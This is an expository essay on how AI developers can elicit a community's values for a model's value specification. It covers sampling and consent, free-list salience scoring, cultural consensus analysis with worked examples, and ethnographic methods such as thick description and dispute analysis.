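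Developers should probably start with the product's users and the requests they will make, then ask which groups would want different answers. The relevant group might be Hausa-speaking farmers for a farming assistant in northern Nigeria, or Muslims in several countries for a chatbot that answers questions about fasting. People other than users can also have a stake. A careers chatbot for students affects their parents too, so its developer should hear from both.

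The model must also detect when a specification applies. It can recognize a language from the user's message, and an app may have access to the user's country. But the model usually can't identify a user's religion unless the user mentions it, and guessing from a name would be intrusive and often wrong. A specification for a religious community therefore works best when users choose it themselves.

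If the group is too broad, its average may describe nobody. Suppose researchers ask how much weight parents' wishes should carry in a young adult's choice of career, from 1 (none) to 10 (decisive). Half the population lives in the countryside and answers 8, 9 or 10 in equal numbers. The other half lives in cities and answers 2, 3 or 4, also in equal numbers. The two averages are 9 and 3, and the national average is 6, an answer that nobody gave. A model that gave parents' wishes moderate weight would seem disrespectful to the rural half and old-fashioned to the urban half.

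Breaking the answers down by place would reveal the split here. But if the disagreement were between two churches with members in both town and country, both places would average 6 and the developer would miss it. It is therefore worth recording several characteristics of each participant and testing statistically for unexpected subgroups.

In the European study, Muslims had the lowest average alignment of any social group, 0.035 below the overall figure, or about 0.4 of a point on a 0-to-10 question. The gap between Sweden, which the models matched best, and Bulgaria, which they matched worst, was about one point on the same scale. Neither gap is enormous, but a specification based on Swedish averages would do little to represent the values of Swedish Muslims.

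### Who gets asked

Once the developer has chosen a group, the way researchers find participants strongly affects what they hear.

| Route | What it offers | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Elders and religious leaders | Knowledge of ritual and precedent; access to the community | Women and young people where older men lead; people who have left the faith |
| Scholars | Careful explanations of concepts | People with little schooling; customs nobody has written about |
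| Community organizations | Trust; quick contact with many members | Non-members, rival groups and the organization's critics |
| Online panels | Large numbers; some privacy from neighbours | People without internet access; speakers of smaller languages |
| Visits to random households | Ordinary people with no position to defend | The diaspora; people who can't speak freely at home |

Van Liemt and colleagues recommend consulting religious scholars and the custodians of religious communities, so that definitions of the sacred come from the communities themselves. This is sensible when a model has to explain a sacred text. But a cleric, though an authority on what the religion requires, may know less about how believers settle a quarrel over money. Leaders also have an interest in how their community's values are described. Interviewing only fathers and clerics about *qeirat* in Iran, for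 example, might leave out what daughters think about men guarding women.

People in a diaspora are easy to overlook because they belong to two places. When van Liemt's team asked people in the United Arab Emirates which parts of their culture AI should never represent, one answered "Pyramids and Egyptian monuments". This respondent was presumably an Egyptian living in the Emirates. Their answer went into the Emirati results, and a survey in Egypt would have missed them.

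The most basic check is to compare the sample with a census by age, sex, region, religion, language and education. The published age table for van Liemt's survey lists no Nigerians over 34, so it is a poor guide to what older Nigerians think. (The table may be faulty, since its percentages for Indonesian men and women add up to 110%.)

Researchers can correct a mild imbalance by weighting. If women over 60 make up 15% of the population but only 10 of 200 participants, each of the ten counts three times. Weighting can't help when a group is absent, and it can make things worse if all ten women came through the same church association, because the association's views then count three times as well.

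A census comparison won't reveal that kind of bias, so researchers should recruit participants through at least two routes and compare their answers. If everyone the elders recommended praises a custom, but people from randomly chosen households are divided over it, the elders' list is probably selective. Researchers can also ask each participant who would disagree with them, then try to reach those people. Women may speak more openly to a female interviewer away from relatives, and dissenters may agree to talk only if nobody local learns that they took part.

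### Consent, payment and control

Participants should know which company is involved, not just that "researchers" will use their answers. They should also know whether the company will use their words to train a model or only to write instructions, who will use the result, and when the deadline for withdrawing is. That deadline should fall before training begins, because removing one interview's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting a recording.

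An individual's consent may not be enough for knowledge that belongs to a group, such as the details of a ceremony. Researchers also need permission from whoever has authority over it. This can conflict with the aim of hearing from dissenters, because those authorities may want critics to keep quiet. A reasonable division is to let a community withhold its shared sacred knowledge while leaving members free to describe their own opinions and experiences. This will be hard to apply in some cases, such as when a woman can't explain her objection to a ritual without describing it.

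In van Liemt's survey, the share of people who said that AI should never represent certain aspects of their culture ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. One Nigerian mentioned prayers and one Cameroonian mentioned ancestral libations. But in every country this group was a minority, and at least a fifth of respondents were unsure. A developer can't assume that a whole community wants a topic excluded, or that silence means permission. Interviewers should stop recording whenever someone asks. Developers can leave a ceremony's private details out of the specification and have the model refer questions about the ceremony to the people responsible for it.

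Payment should cover the time people spend on interviews and on reviewing drafts. The rate should be fair locally but not so high that people feel unable to refuse, and it shouldn't depend on what they say. If an organization helps with recruitment, paying participants directly keeps its leaders from deciding who benefits.

The agreement should also say who owns the recordings, the transcripts, the specification and any training examples developers derive from them. Otherwise a company could return the recordings and keep everything of commercial value. One option is for the community to own all four and license them for a single product and a fixed period. A veto over release helps enforce these terms, provided the agreement states who holds it and what it covers. Without a veto, participants may be giving advice that the company is free to ignore, a common criticism of participatory projects.

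### The CARE principles and a Hawaiian example

The best-known rules of this kind are the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance. Participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted them in November 2018, according to ELOKA, a data service for Arctic communities' knowledge. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) recounts that the alliance published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds a focus on the people whom the data describe.

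CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, so a company that uses their values to improve a product should offer them something in return, perhaps a model that works well in their language. Authority to control includes a say in how data represent Indigenous peoples, according to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*. For a value specification, that means approving the wording as well as the interviews. Responsibility covers good relationships, building people's skills, and support for Indigenous languages and worldviews. Ethics covers harm, justice and future use, including uses not yet planned.

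The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* treats these concerns as relevant beyond Indigenous data. However, applying the principles can make findings harder to check. Under FAIR, researchers would ideally publish their interviews, but a community may refuse. Outsiders then have to rely on summaries or on an independent reviewer whom the community accepts. The principles also don't settle who may speak for a people, so gatekeepers remain a problem.

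The Kaiapuni Assessment of Educational Outcomes, which tests pupils in schools that teach entirely in Hawaiian, shows how such rules can work in practice. Most of the analysts who study its results can't read Hawaiian, and its question writers aren't statisticians. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes how the programme used AI to work out why 58 questions had performed badly.

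The programme had a written policy with seven commitments: to handle student data carefully, protect the language, provide fair access, teach well, be open about AI, consider environmental impact, and put human expertise before efficiency. Each AI project needed an approved plan that covered its possible weaknesses and social effects. The team put the test questions in a closed workspace in Google's NotebookLM, which deleted its session history and passed nothing on for model training. They then used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn the analysis into readable briefs. Anthropic kept sessions for 30 days, and the team gave Claude no direct access to secure test material, to comply with the data rules.

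Programme staff who knew the language and culture had to approve any guidance before it reached the question writers. They kept at least one serious mistake out of the writers' training. The AI had assumed that certain grammatical constructions were errors, although Hawaiian speakers value them highly.

This is the programme's own account, and the project analysed test questions without eliciting any values. Programme staff also had the final say, and they may not share the views of every parent or Hawaiian speaker. Still, a developer could copy the procedure by agreeing on the rules first, getting the plan approved, controlling where the data go, and giving local reviewers the power to reject results.

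### The risk of freezing a culture

Some critics would object to eliciting a culture's values at all, because writing down "the values of the Yoruba" treats a culture as having a fixed core that all its members share. They argue that this is essentialism and that it favours whoever got to describe the core. Van Liemt and colleagues concede that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes. Wightman and colleagues add that people with a minority view may not fit any of the usual demographic categories, so even a careful breakdown can miss them.

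The objection is stronger for AI than for an ethnography in a library. A model may repeat the same description to millions of people, including teenagers who are still working out what they think. A leader who opposes a reform could also cite the specification as proof that the reform is foreign.

However, the problem remains if a developer writes nothing down, because the model still leans by default towards the values of a few rich countries. People can at least criticize and change a written specification.

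A record of a community's values should include its disagreements. An entry on careers might state that most participants over 50 thought parents should have the final word, that most under 30 wanted them consulted but not obeyed, and that several women from outside the main church rejected both positions. It could then instruct the model to ask what the user's family expects and what the user wants, without presenting either as the culture's answer. This approach works only if the researchers found the people who disagree, so the entry should also state how they recruited participants and who is missing.

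Each entry also needs a date. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) reports that disagreement within countries seems to be rising in some places and falling in others. Taras and colleagues found that power distance scores had fallen steadily worldwide. A date alone doesn't keep a specification current, so a developer should also schedule repeat interviews.

People also belong to several groups at once. A Yoruba Muslim nurse in Berlin may want a model to consider her religion when she asks about a funeral, and German workplace norms when she asks how to disagree with a doctor. The developer could let her combine, change or switch off specifications. If two of them conflict, the model should ask her which matters more in this case, and what she says about herself should override what either specification predicts about her.

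## Collecting value terms and testing whether they are shared

Once a developer has chosen a group and agreed with it on the conditions of the research, researchers can ask people which values matter to them. They first collect words and phrases in the local language, such as *qeirat* in Persian or *gai bolokhgüi* in Mongolian. They then test whether people across the group agree about them, since a term that comes up in 20 interviews may still express the view of one congregation or one generation.

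### Three ways to gather terms

Free listing, which Berniūnas used in Mongolia, is the quickest method. Researchers record the answers in the order people give them. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017), in *AnthroTools*, point out that participants don't have to choose from fixed options, that people who struggle with rating scales find the task easy, and that researchers can sort the answers afterwards however they like. Its weakness is that a list contains only what people can put into a word or two on the spot.

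A dictionary can supply words that people know but don't think of in an interview. The idea is that a community eventually coins words for the differences between people that matter to it. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and pulled out almost 18,000 words for describing people. Others have since searched for value words in languages such as Estonian and Dutch. Typically, several native speakers go through the dictionary separately and mark each word that could complete a sentence like "A person should have ...". They drop words that few people know, merge close synonyms, and ask ordinary speakers how important each remaining word is as a guide in their lives.

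That last step matters because a dictionary can include a word for a value, such as "chivalry", whether or not anyone still cares about it. Dictionaries also tend to overrepresent the written language of educated people, and many smaller languages don't have a large dictionary. A search for single words could miss a phrase like *gai bolokhgüi*.

Interviews about admired and disliked people take the longest but give the most detail. Many people would find it hard to define humility but easy to describe how an uncle behaved after he got rich. The interviewer asks the participant to think of someone they respect, without naming them, and to describe something that person did. The interviewer then asks what was admirable about it and what a less admirable person would have done, before moving on to somebody the participant can't stand. A South African project built a personality questionnaire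 from descriptions of people in 11 languages. Transcribing and sorting the stories is laborious, so researchers might interview 20 or 30 people this way and collect free lists from many more.

Asking about both good and bad people is useful because the answers aren't simply opposites. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues asked roughly 650 people in eight societies to list up to five behaviours that make someone good and up to five that make someone bad. The leading answers for a good person were generosity, helpfulness and honesty, while those for a bad person were theft, dishonesty, violence and the use of drugs or alcohol. Sobriety and leaving other people's property alone were not among the leading answers for a good person, presumably because people take them for granted until someone falls short.

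### Measuring salience

Researchers usually rank the terms by salience, which reflects how often and how early people mention them. The standard measure is Smith's *S*, after the anthropologist J. Jerome Smith. If a person lists $L$ items and puts a term in position $R$, the term scores $(L-R+1)/L$ for that person, or 0 if it is absent. Smith's *S* is the average over all $N$ people:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L_i-R_i+1}{L_i}.$$

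Suppose four people list what makes a good neighbour, and we want the salience of "doesn't gossip":

| Person | Position of "doesn't gossip" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1st of 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| B | 2nd of 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| C | Absent | 0.00 |
| D | 3rd of 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The scores add up to 2.42, and dividing by four gives 0.60.

The formula combines how many people mention a term with how early they list it, and a developer may want to keep these apart. For example, *S* is 0.40 both when four people in ten put a term first and when eight in ten put it third in a list of four, if nobody else mentions it. It is therefore sensible to report the share of people who mentioned a term alongside its salience. The score also depends on the length of each list. Third place scores 0.33 in a list of three and 0.90 in a list of 20, and a term listed alone scores 1.

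Small samples make the scores unreliable. Most free-list research reports single scores without a margin of error, according to Major-Smith and Purzycki's *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*. They demonstrate bootstrapping as one remedy. A computer draws a new sample of the same size at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and recalculates *S*. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results indicates how much the score might have differed with other participants. For the four neighbours above, 95% of the recalculated scores would fall between about 0.19 and 0.92, so the figure of 0.60 is almost useless. With a few dozen lists, the range becomes much narrower.

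Coders also have to decide which answers count as the same. "Burglars", "robbery" and "thieves" can probably all go under stealing, and if one person's list then contains stealing twice, researchers usually count only the earlier mention. But merging answers can erase the local concepts the exercise is meant to find. If a coder files *gai bolokhgüi* under "considerate", the Mongolian idea is lost before the analysis. Purzycki's team translated all their lists into English before coding them, which was practical for eight societies but would be a mistake when the aim is to find local concepts. Native speakers should sort the answers in the original language, and the data file should keep the original words next to the codes.

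### Free lists from eight societies

As part of the same project, Bendixen, Apicella and colleagues (2021), in *Appealing to the minds of gods*, first interviewed people to find out which gods and spirits were important in each society. From these they chose one god that people considered knowledgeable, punitive and concerned with how people treat each other, such as Shiva or the Christian God, and one local god or spirit that fitted this description less well. They identified no such local god or spirit in Lovu, Fiji. A new sample then listed up to five things that please each god and up to five that anger it, and did the same for the police as a secular comparison. Between 443 and 588 people answered each question.

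Stealing, lies, violence and disobedience were the four leading answers about what angers moralistic gods and what angers the police. Answers about local gods were more varied. The table shows the most salient answer in each society to three of the project's questions, with Smith's *S* in brackets. The last column uses broad categories, which score higher than single items because they combine more answers.

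| Society | A good person | A bad person | What angers the local god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Is generous (0.40) | Steals (0.46) | Ritual matters (0.22) |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Is hospitable (0.45) | Steals (0.37) | The state or qualities of people (0.22) |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Is loving (0.40) | Murders (0.34) | Moral wrongs (0.47) |
| Lovu, Fiji | Is honest (0.38) | Steals (0.36) | No local god identified |
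| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church (0.39) | Steals (0.33) | Religious matters (0.73) |
| Mauritius | Speaks well (0.33) | Is violent (0.30) | Ritual matters (0.40) |
| Marajó, Brazil | Is helpful (0.18) | Is *ignorante* (0.14) | Moral wrongs (0.39) |
| Tyva Republic, Russia | Is honest (0.28) | Is dishonest (0.35) | Harm to nature (0.69) |

Some of these answers have no obvious place in moral foundations theory or in Curry's theory of morality as cooperation. In Mauritius, "speaking well" means being polite and considerate rather than rude or obscene. In Marajó, an *ignorante* is someone who ignores other people's opinions and considers their own superior, not someone who lacks knowledge. However, the term *ignorante* has low salience, so people there evidently had many different ideas about what makes someone bad.

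Lists can also mislead anyone who doesn't know the place. On Yasawa, people said that the ancestor spirits dislike faith, truth and the grace of God. Bendixen and colleagues explain that the local churches regard ancestor worship as illegitimate, so the answers reflect competition between two religions. A developer who didn't know this might conclude that islanders see their ancestors as enemies of honesty. The same spirits were said to be most pleased by "substance use or abuse", because the coders had put kava in that category. Kava is a mildly sedative drink that Fijians share at ceremonies where they settle disagreements and plan joint work.

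There is some evidence that what people list is related to how they behave. Purzycki's team had participants privately roll a die to decide which of two cups each of 30 coins should go into, which made cheating easy. One cup was for a distant stranger and the other for the player or someone in the player's community. People who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty in their lists were slightly more likely to follow the rules. Religious beliefs predicted honest play better than these mentions did, and the team couldn't tell whether living among people who mentioned honesty made any difference.

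### How the question shapes the answers

Bendixen and colleagues found little overlap between what people said their gods care about and what they said makes a person good or bad. In Tyva, people said the spirit-masters of the land are angered mainly by pollution and damage to nature, but they described a bad person as dishonest above all. A developer who asked Tyvans only about good and bad people could easily miss how they think people should behave at a spring or in a forest.

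A survey by Google researchers illustrates the problem on a larger scale. Van Liemt and colleagues asked respondents in 13 countries to pick the identities most important to their culture. They also asked open questions between September 2024 and January 2025, including which "artifacts, practices, or other attributes" of their culture the respondents considered most important. People named landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate, dishes such as feijoada in Brazil and harees in the United Arab Emirates, and festivals such as New Yam in Nigeria.

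*Cultural Authenticity* (Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used the answers from nine of these countries as a baseline for judging how AI models describe each culture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 preset categories, plus "other". Architecture and physical spaces received 45% of the labels, customs 14% and cuisine 7%. Values, norms, beliefs and morality together received under 7% overall, ranging from 2% in Mexico to 12% in Brazil.

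The question put the word "artifacts" first and people named artifacts, so the answers don't show that Mexicans care more about buildings than about how to live. The sorting may also have hidden values. One Japanese respondent mentioned shrines, temples, visiting graves and the Obon festival, when families honour their dead. A sense of duty to ancestors may connect these, but a count of labels can't show it. The researchers checked 258 of the labelled answers and judged 97% of the labels correct, but this check covered only the labels Gemini applied, not the ones it left out.

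Near the beginning of the same survey, respondents explained in their own words what they understood by "culture". Their answers give some idea of what a different question would have produced. An Indian respondent wrote about a group's shared beliefs, values and practices, and one in Cameroon described attitudes that people pass down through generations without questioning them. These answers describe culture in general, and respondents would need a more specific question to name the values themselves.

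For a careers chatbot, a better question might be: "In your own opinion, what should a good son or daughter do? Please tell me everything you can think of." The interviewer would then ask what a good son or daughter should never do. This wording has several advantages:

- It asks about conduct, so "the cathedral" is no longer a natural answer.
- "Good" and "should" are easier to translate than "moral".
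- It concerns a role that matters for the requests the chatbot will receive. "A good person" would be the better choice for a general assistant.
- It gives no examples for people to copy.
- "In your own opinion" makes clear whose view the interviewer wants.

Interviewers can read the finished list back and ask what else belongs on it. If someone names a temple, the interviewer can ask what people ought to do there. To test whether a new question is better than the old one, researchers could randomly assign 20 people to each and compare how many answers in each group describe how someone ought to act.

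### Cultural consensus analysis

A term's salience doesn't show whether people agree about it. Half the participants may mention obedience to parents because they believe in it, and the rest because they are tired of hearing about it. So researchers turn the most salient terms into questions that every participant answers, such as "Is it wrong to contradict your father in front of guests?" Taking the majority answer to each question gives the same weight to someone who knows the local customs and someone who is guessing, and it doesn't show whether the answers to different questions come from one shared outlook.

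In 1986, Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published cultural consensus analysis, a method that uses agreement between people to infer whether they share one set of answers, and what those answers are. A teacher who has lost the answer key to an exam could use the same approach. Students who know the material will tend to give the same answers, while those who guess will agree with others only by luck, so the teacher can work out from the pattern of agreement who knows the material and what the right answers probably are.

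In the yes/no version, each person knows the culture's answer to a question with probability $p$, called their competence. Someone who doesn't know tosses a mental coin. Take two people with competences $p_1$ and $p_2$. With probability $p_1p_2$ they both know the answer, and then they are certain to match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. Their overall match rate is therefore

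$$M_{12}=p_1p_2+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p_1p_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+p_1p_2),$$

which we can rearrange as

$$2M_{12}-1=p_1p_2.$$

The left side is the match rate corrected for luck. It is 0 for two people who match half the time, as two coin-tossers would, and 1 for two people who always match. The corrected agreement between two people thus equals the product of their competences. (With $K$ answer options instead of two, the corrected agreement is $(KM_{12}-1)/(K-1)$.)

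Suppose three people answer a long list of questions and match at these rates:

| Pair | Match rate | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.56 = $p_1p_2$ |
| 1 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.48 = $p_1p_3$ |
| 2 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.42 = $p_2p_3$ |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the first person's competence:

$$p_1^2=\frac{0.56\times0.48}{0.42}=0.64.$$

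So $p_1$ is 0.8, which makes $p_2$ 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 and $p_3$ 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. We have worked out each person's competence, meaning how well they know the culture's answers, without knowing any of the answers ourselves. Twenty people form 190 pairs but have only 20 competences, so no set of competences will fit every pair exactly, and software looks for the closest fit.

The next step is to infer the answers. A person gives the culture's answer if they know it or guess it correctly, which has probability $p+(1-p)/2$. That is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for our three people. Suppose the first says that contradicting your father in front of guests is wrong, and the other two say it isn't. If the culture's answer is yes, the probability of this result is 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.027. If it is no, the probability is 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.068. Assuming that both answers were equally likely to begin with,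 Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{0.027}{0.027+0.068}\approx0.28.$$

The answers of the two less competent people together outweigh the answer of the most competent one. If only the first two people had answered, "yes" would have been more likely to be correct, with a probability of 0.61.

These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the whole group shares one set of answers. People must also answer independently, which they won't do if a father sits in on his daughter's interview or neighbours compare answers. The questions must belong to one domain and be about equally difficult, because the model uses a single competence score for each person. Someone who knows a lot about weddings but nothing about farming doesn't fit the model if half the questions concern farming. Finally, people who don't know an answer must be equally likely to guess yes or no. Because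 some people agree with almost anything an interviewer suggests, it helps to word the questions so that "yes" is the expected answer to about half of them.

The term "competence" can be misleading when the subject is values. A competence score measures how closely a person's answers match the shared ones, not the person's moral merit. Someone who rejects a custom may well understand it better than those who follow it.

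### Checking for a single shared culture

If everyone draws on the same answers, the agreement between any two people depends only on their competence, apart from noise. Researchers test this by calculating the eigenvalues of the table of corrected agreement, which measure the strength of the separate patterns in it. By the usual rule of thumb, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. If the sample is split evenly between two groups with unrelated answers, the two patterns are equally strong and the ratio is about 1.

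This check can fail even when the data meet all the assumptions. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane simulated 5,000 surveys in which eight people answered eight questions with three options each. Everyone belonged to a single culture and had a competence of 0.6, yet only 1.2% of the surveys reached a ratio of 3. They conclude that the threshold may need to depend on the size of the survey, and suggest simulating surveys the size of one's own to see which ratios are normal. A survey of 30 people with a competence of 0.6 answering 40 yes/no questions should normally pass.

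A sample can also pass the check when it contains more than one culture. If a majority and a minority give unrelated answers, with equal competence within each group, the ratio of the eigenvalues is roughly the ratio of the group sizes. A minority that makes up a fifth of the sample would give a ratio of about 4, and the survey would pass as a single culture. Members of the minority would have estimated competences near zero, as though they were guessing. Researchers should therefore check whether the low scorers agree with each other, which would mean they share a different set of answers. Negative competences are another warning sign, since they can mean that some people systematically give the opposite of the majority's answers.

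When the check fails, researchers should first rule out a fault in the data, such as too few questions or a question coded backwards. If the data are sound, there are three main possibilities. The sample may contain several groups, in which case researchers can look at who agrees with whom, see whether the division follows age, sex, region or religion, and analyse each group separately. The questions may cover several domains, so that people share views about hospitality but not about marriage, and each topic needs its own analysis. Or there may be no consensus, in which case the specification should describe the disagreement. Researchers shouldn't remove dissenters just to raise the ratio to 3.

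### An application to language models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the method to compare people with AI models. They took 146 questions in 12 areas from the World Values Survey, along with people's answers from ten countries, five of them ethnically diverse and five less so. They then asked ten language models how someone from each country would answer, using six versions of the prompt, for 60 sets of answers per country. They measured agreement with correlations instead of match rates because most of the questions use scales. To find the consensus answer, they averaged the answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence, and rounded the result to the nearest option.

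Two measures compared the models' consensus with the people's. The first was the share of questions on which both had the same consensus answer. The second was how much more of the variation in answers the strongest pattern explained among the models than among the people. A positive figure on the second measure means the models agreed with each other more than the people did.

| Area | Same answer, diverse countries | Same answer, less diverse countries | Models' extra agreement, diverse countries | Models' extra agreement, less diverse countries |
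|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

The models' answers about corruption and religion mostly matched people's, but understated the disagreement within each country. On science and technology, the models gave similar answers to one another, and these usually differed from people's.

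There are reasons to be cautious about the figures. Half of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are hardly independent informants, and this probably explains some of the extra agreement. Counting each model six times could also have increased agreement, although Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each prompt separately too and found that the subject area still mattered more than the wording. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old. The competence formula ignores minus signs, so someone who consistently contradicted the consensus would score as highly as someone who shared it.

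A more basic problem is that many of the questions have no culturally correct answer. Those on happiness and well-being include questions about how often the respondent's family has gone without food or medicine in the past year. A Peruvian who has never gone hungry isn't less competent in Peruvian culture than one who has, so the poor results in this area may reveal little about whether models understand the countries. Consensus analysis is better suited to questions about what people ought to do or what others expect of them.

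The comparison also mixes two kinds of question, because the people surveyed answered for themselves while the models had to predict what somebody else would say. That difference in wording can change the results considerably when the participants are human.

### One's own values and other people's

People are poor judges of what their compatriots value. Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018), in *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased*, had a representative sample of 1,184 people in Greater Manchester fill in one of Schwartz's questionnaires twice, once for themselves and once for a typical resident. If people judged each other correctly, the two sets of averages would be the same. They differed on all ten values, including these six, on a scale from 1 to 6:

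| Value | Own rating | Rating for a typical resident |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.66 | 4.03 |
| Universalism | 4.51 | 3.59 |
| Tradition | 4.02 | 3.43 |
| Conformity | 3.91 | 3.24 |
| Hedonism | 3.64 | 4.27 |
| Power | 2.82 | 3.58 |

People imagine the typical resident as more selfish and less traditional than residents say they are. Part of the gap may come from residents flattering themselves, since few people like to admit that they want power. But self-flattery doesn't so easily explain the difference on tradition.

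The team found something similar in Brazil. They asked 105 Brazilians, 60% of whom had a degree, how important obedience, religiosity and tradition were to a typical compatriot. The average was 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a representative sample of more than 1,000 Brazilians who rated the same values for themselves, it was 5.57. A developer who relied on educated informants to describe "Brazilian values" would have underestimated how traditional Brazilians say they are. Outsiders can do even worse. Brazilian students who had lived in the United States put the importance of power, prestige and success to Americans at 6.40, while Americans' own average was 4.20. (Only 24 students had been there, but the gap is very large.)

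This is a particular problem for consensus analysis, which measures only agreement. If everyone in a town wrongly believes that their neighbours care mostly about money, questions about "people here" will produce a clear consensus, high competence scores and a high eigenvalue ratio. The method would correctly identify the shared belief but would not show that it is false.

Interviewers should therefore ask "What do you think a person should do?" and "What would most people here say a person should do?" separately, and researchers should never pool the answers. It is also best to specify who "people here" are. German students in the same research rated the importance of benevolence at 5.39 for themselves, 5.16 for their families and 4.17 for their country, so the answer depends heavily on whether someone is thinking of relatives or strangers.

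Developers can use both people's own views and their beliefs about what others think. Suppose most parents in a town say they would accept a daughter's decision to become a musician, but also say that other parents there would be ashamed. The parents' own views are better evidence of what people in the town value. Their beliefs about each other help predict what relatives will say to the daughter. A model response such as "people in your community disapprove of this" would repeat the parents' mistake about each other and might reinforce it.

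## Finding out what a value term means in local life

On the Fijian island of Yasawa, stealing was the most salient answer to what makes someone bad. But Rita Anne McNamara, Ara Norenzayan and Joseph Henrich, who combined fieldwork there with experiments, reported in 2016 that villagers find it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from someone they know in the village. Many who get jobs at the resorts soon lose them for stealing. The researchers suggest a link with the islanders' custom of sharing goods according to need. A chatbot given only the information that Yasawans condemn stealing could be badly wrong about how a dismissed worker's family sees the matter.

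Free lists and consensus analysis can show that people share a value, but a specification must also state when and to whom the value applies, what outranks it, and what counts as a breach. Researchers could ask a whole sample these questions, but they first need to know enough about local life to think of them.

Telling everyone the same invented story doesn't solve the problem. In a 2016 study by Clark Barrett and colleagues, people in ten societies judged short stories about theft, poisoning and other offences. People on the island of Yasawa gave all the acts similarly mild ratings, whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber points out that the theft in the story took place among strangers, although nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. He also suspects that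 the islanders pointed to the middle of the scale because they thought this was the proper way to answer. Barrett replied that researchers must choose between gathering comparable data from many societies and explaining each result in depth, and that his team had deliberately chosen comparability. That choice is reasonable for measuring variation, but a developer writing for one community needs to know why people answered as they did.

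### Living alongside people

Ethnographers get such explanations mainly through participant observation, which means living in a community, joining in its daily life and taking detailed notes. A researcher who wants to know what "respect" means there would write down each occasion when someone uses the word or complains about a lack of respect. The notes should cover who was present, how they were related, what happened just before and how the others reacted. The researcher then asks the people involved what they thought was going on, and looks for cases that don't fit the rule inferred so far.

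The notes also have to include what an act means to the people involved. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed that a twitch, a wink and a parody of a wink can all be the same movement of the eyelid. What he called a thin description covers only the movement, so it doesn't distinguish the three. A thick description also includes the meaning.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the term famous with his account of cockfights in Bali. Men there bet on which of two birds will kill the other, and at important matches the owners and their allies stake large sums at even odds. Geertz found that a man almost never bets against a bird from his own kin group and feels obliged to back it whatever its chances, so his bets reflect his loyalties. Someone who saw only the betting records might instead conclude that Balinese men love risk. The useful finding for a specification is a rule about loyalty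 that applies to kin in public contests with rivals.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, uses both examples to argue that AI developers rely on thin descriptions when they infer values from people's behaviour and stated preferences. She recommends thick description instead, but admits that fieldwork is impractical because it typically lasts one to three years. Few companies would wait that long, and the model might be obsolete before the fieldwork ended.

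Shorter fieldwork can succeed if the question is narrow and the researcher already has a way into the community. The Filipino researcher Nicdao-Henson spent three months in a village in Quezon province, living with a cousin's family, to study how people there think about time. A foreigner might have needed those three months just to learn to hold a conversation. Even a well-prepared researcher will miss things in three months, such as the fasting season or a quarrel over an inheritance. Several short visits at different times of year would help the researcher see seasonal events, and asking about past disputes can partly make up for missing rare ones.

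### Learning from disputes

Disputes are especially useful because they force people to say which value should take priority. In *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), the lawyer Karl Llewellyn and the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel worked out the rules of the Cheyenne, a people of the American plains, largely from past disputes. In one of them, a man borrowed a horse while its owner was away and left his bow and arrow as a token. When he hadn't returned the horse after about a year, the owner took the matter to the leaders of his soldier society. The borrower brought the horse back, explained himself and offered another horse too. The leaders considered the matter settled but announced that from then on nobody could borrow a horse without asking.

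A free list from the same camp might have contained "generous" and "doesn't take other people's things". The dispute shows how these fitted together: friends could freely use each other's property up to a point, but keeping it too long was a breach, and compensation repaired the friendship. The dispute also shows this rule changing.

A researcher would collect perhaps 20 recent disputes about the matters the AI system will deal with, and find out what each side appealed to, who decided, and whether the loser accepted the result. The researcher should hear both sides separately, since the winner's account tends to become the official one. Disputes also give a rather gloomy picture of a community, because people tend to forget the many dealings that went smoothly.

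### Informants and respondents

Robert Levy, a psychiatrist who did fieldwork in Tahiti and Nepal, developed what he called person-centered interviewing. He and the anthropologist Douglas Hollan distinguish between interviewing someone as an informant, who explains how things are done in the community, and as a respondent, who talks about their own life. For example, an interviewer could ask a Tahitian man, as an informant, how and why Tahitians perform a painful rite of passage for boys. The interviewer could also ask him, as a respondent, what he felt during his own rite, whether it changed his life and what he thinks of it now.

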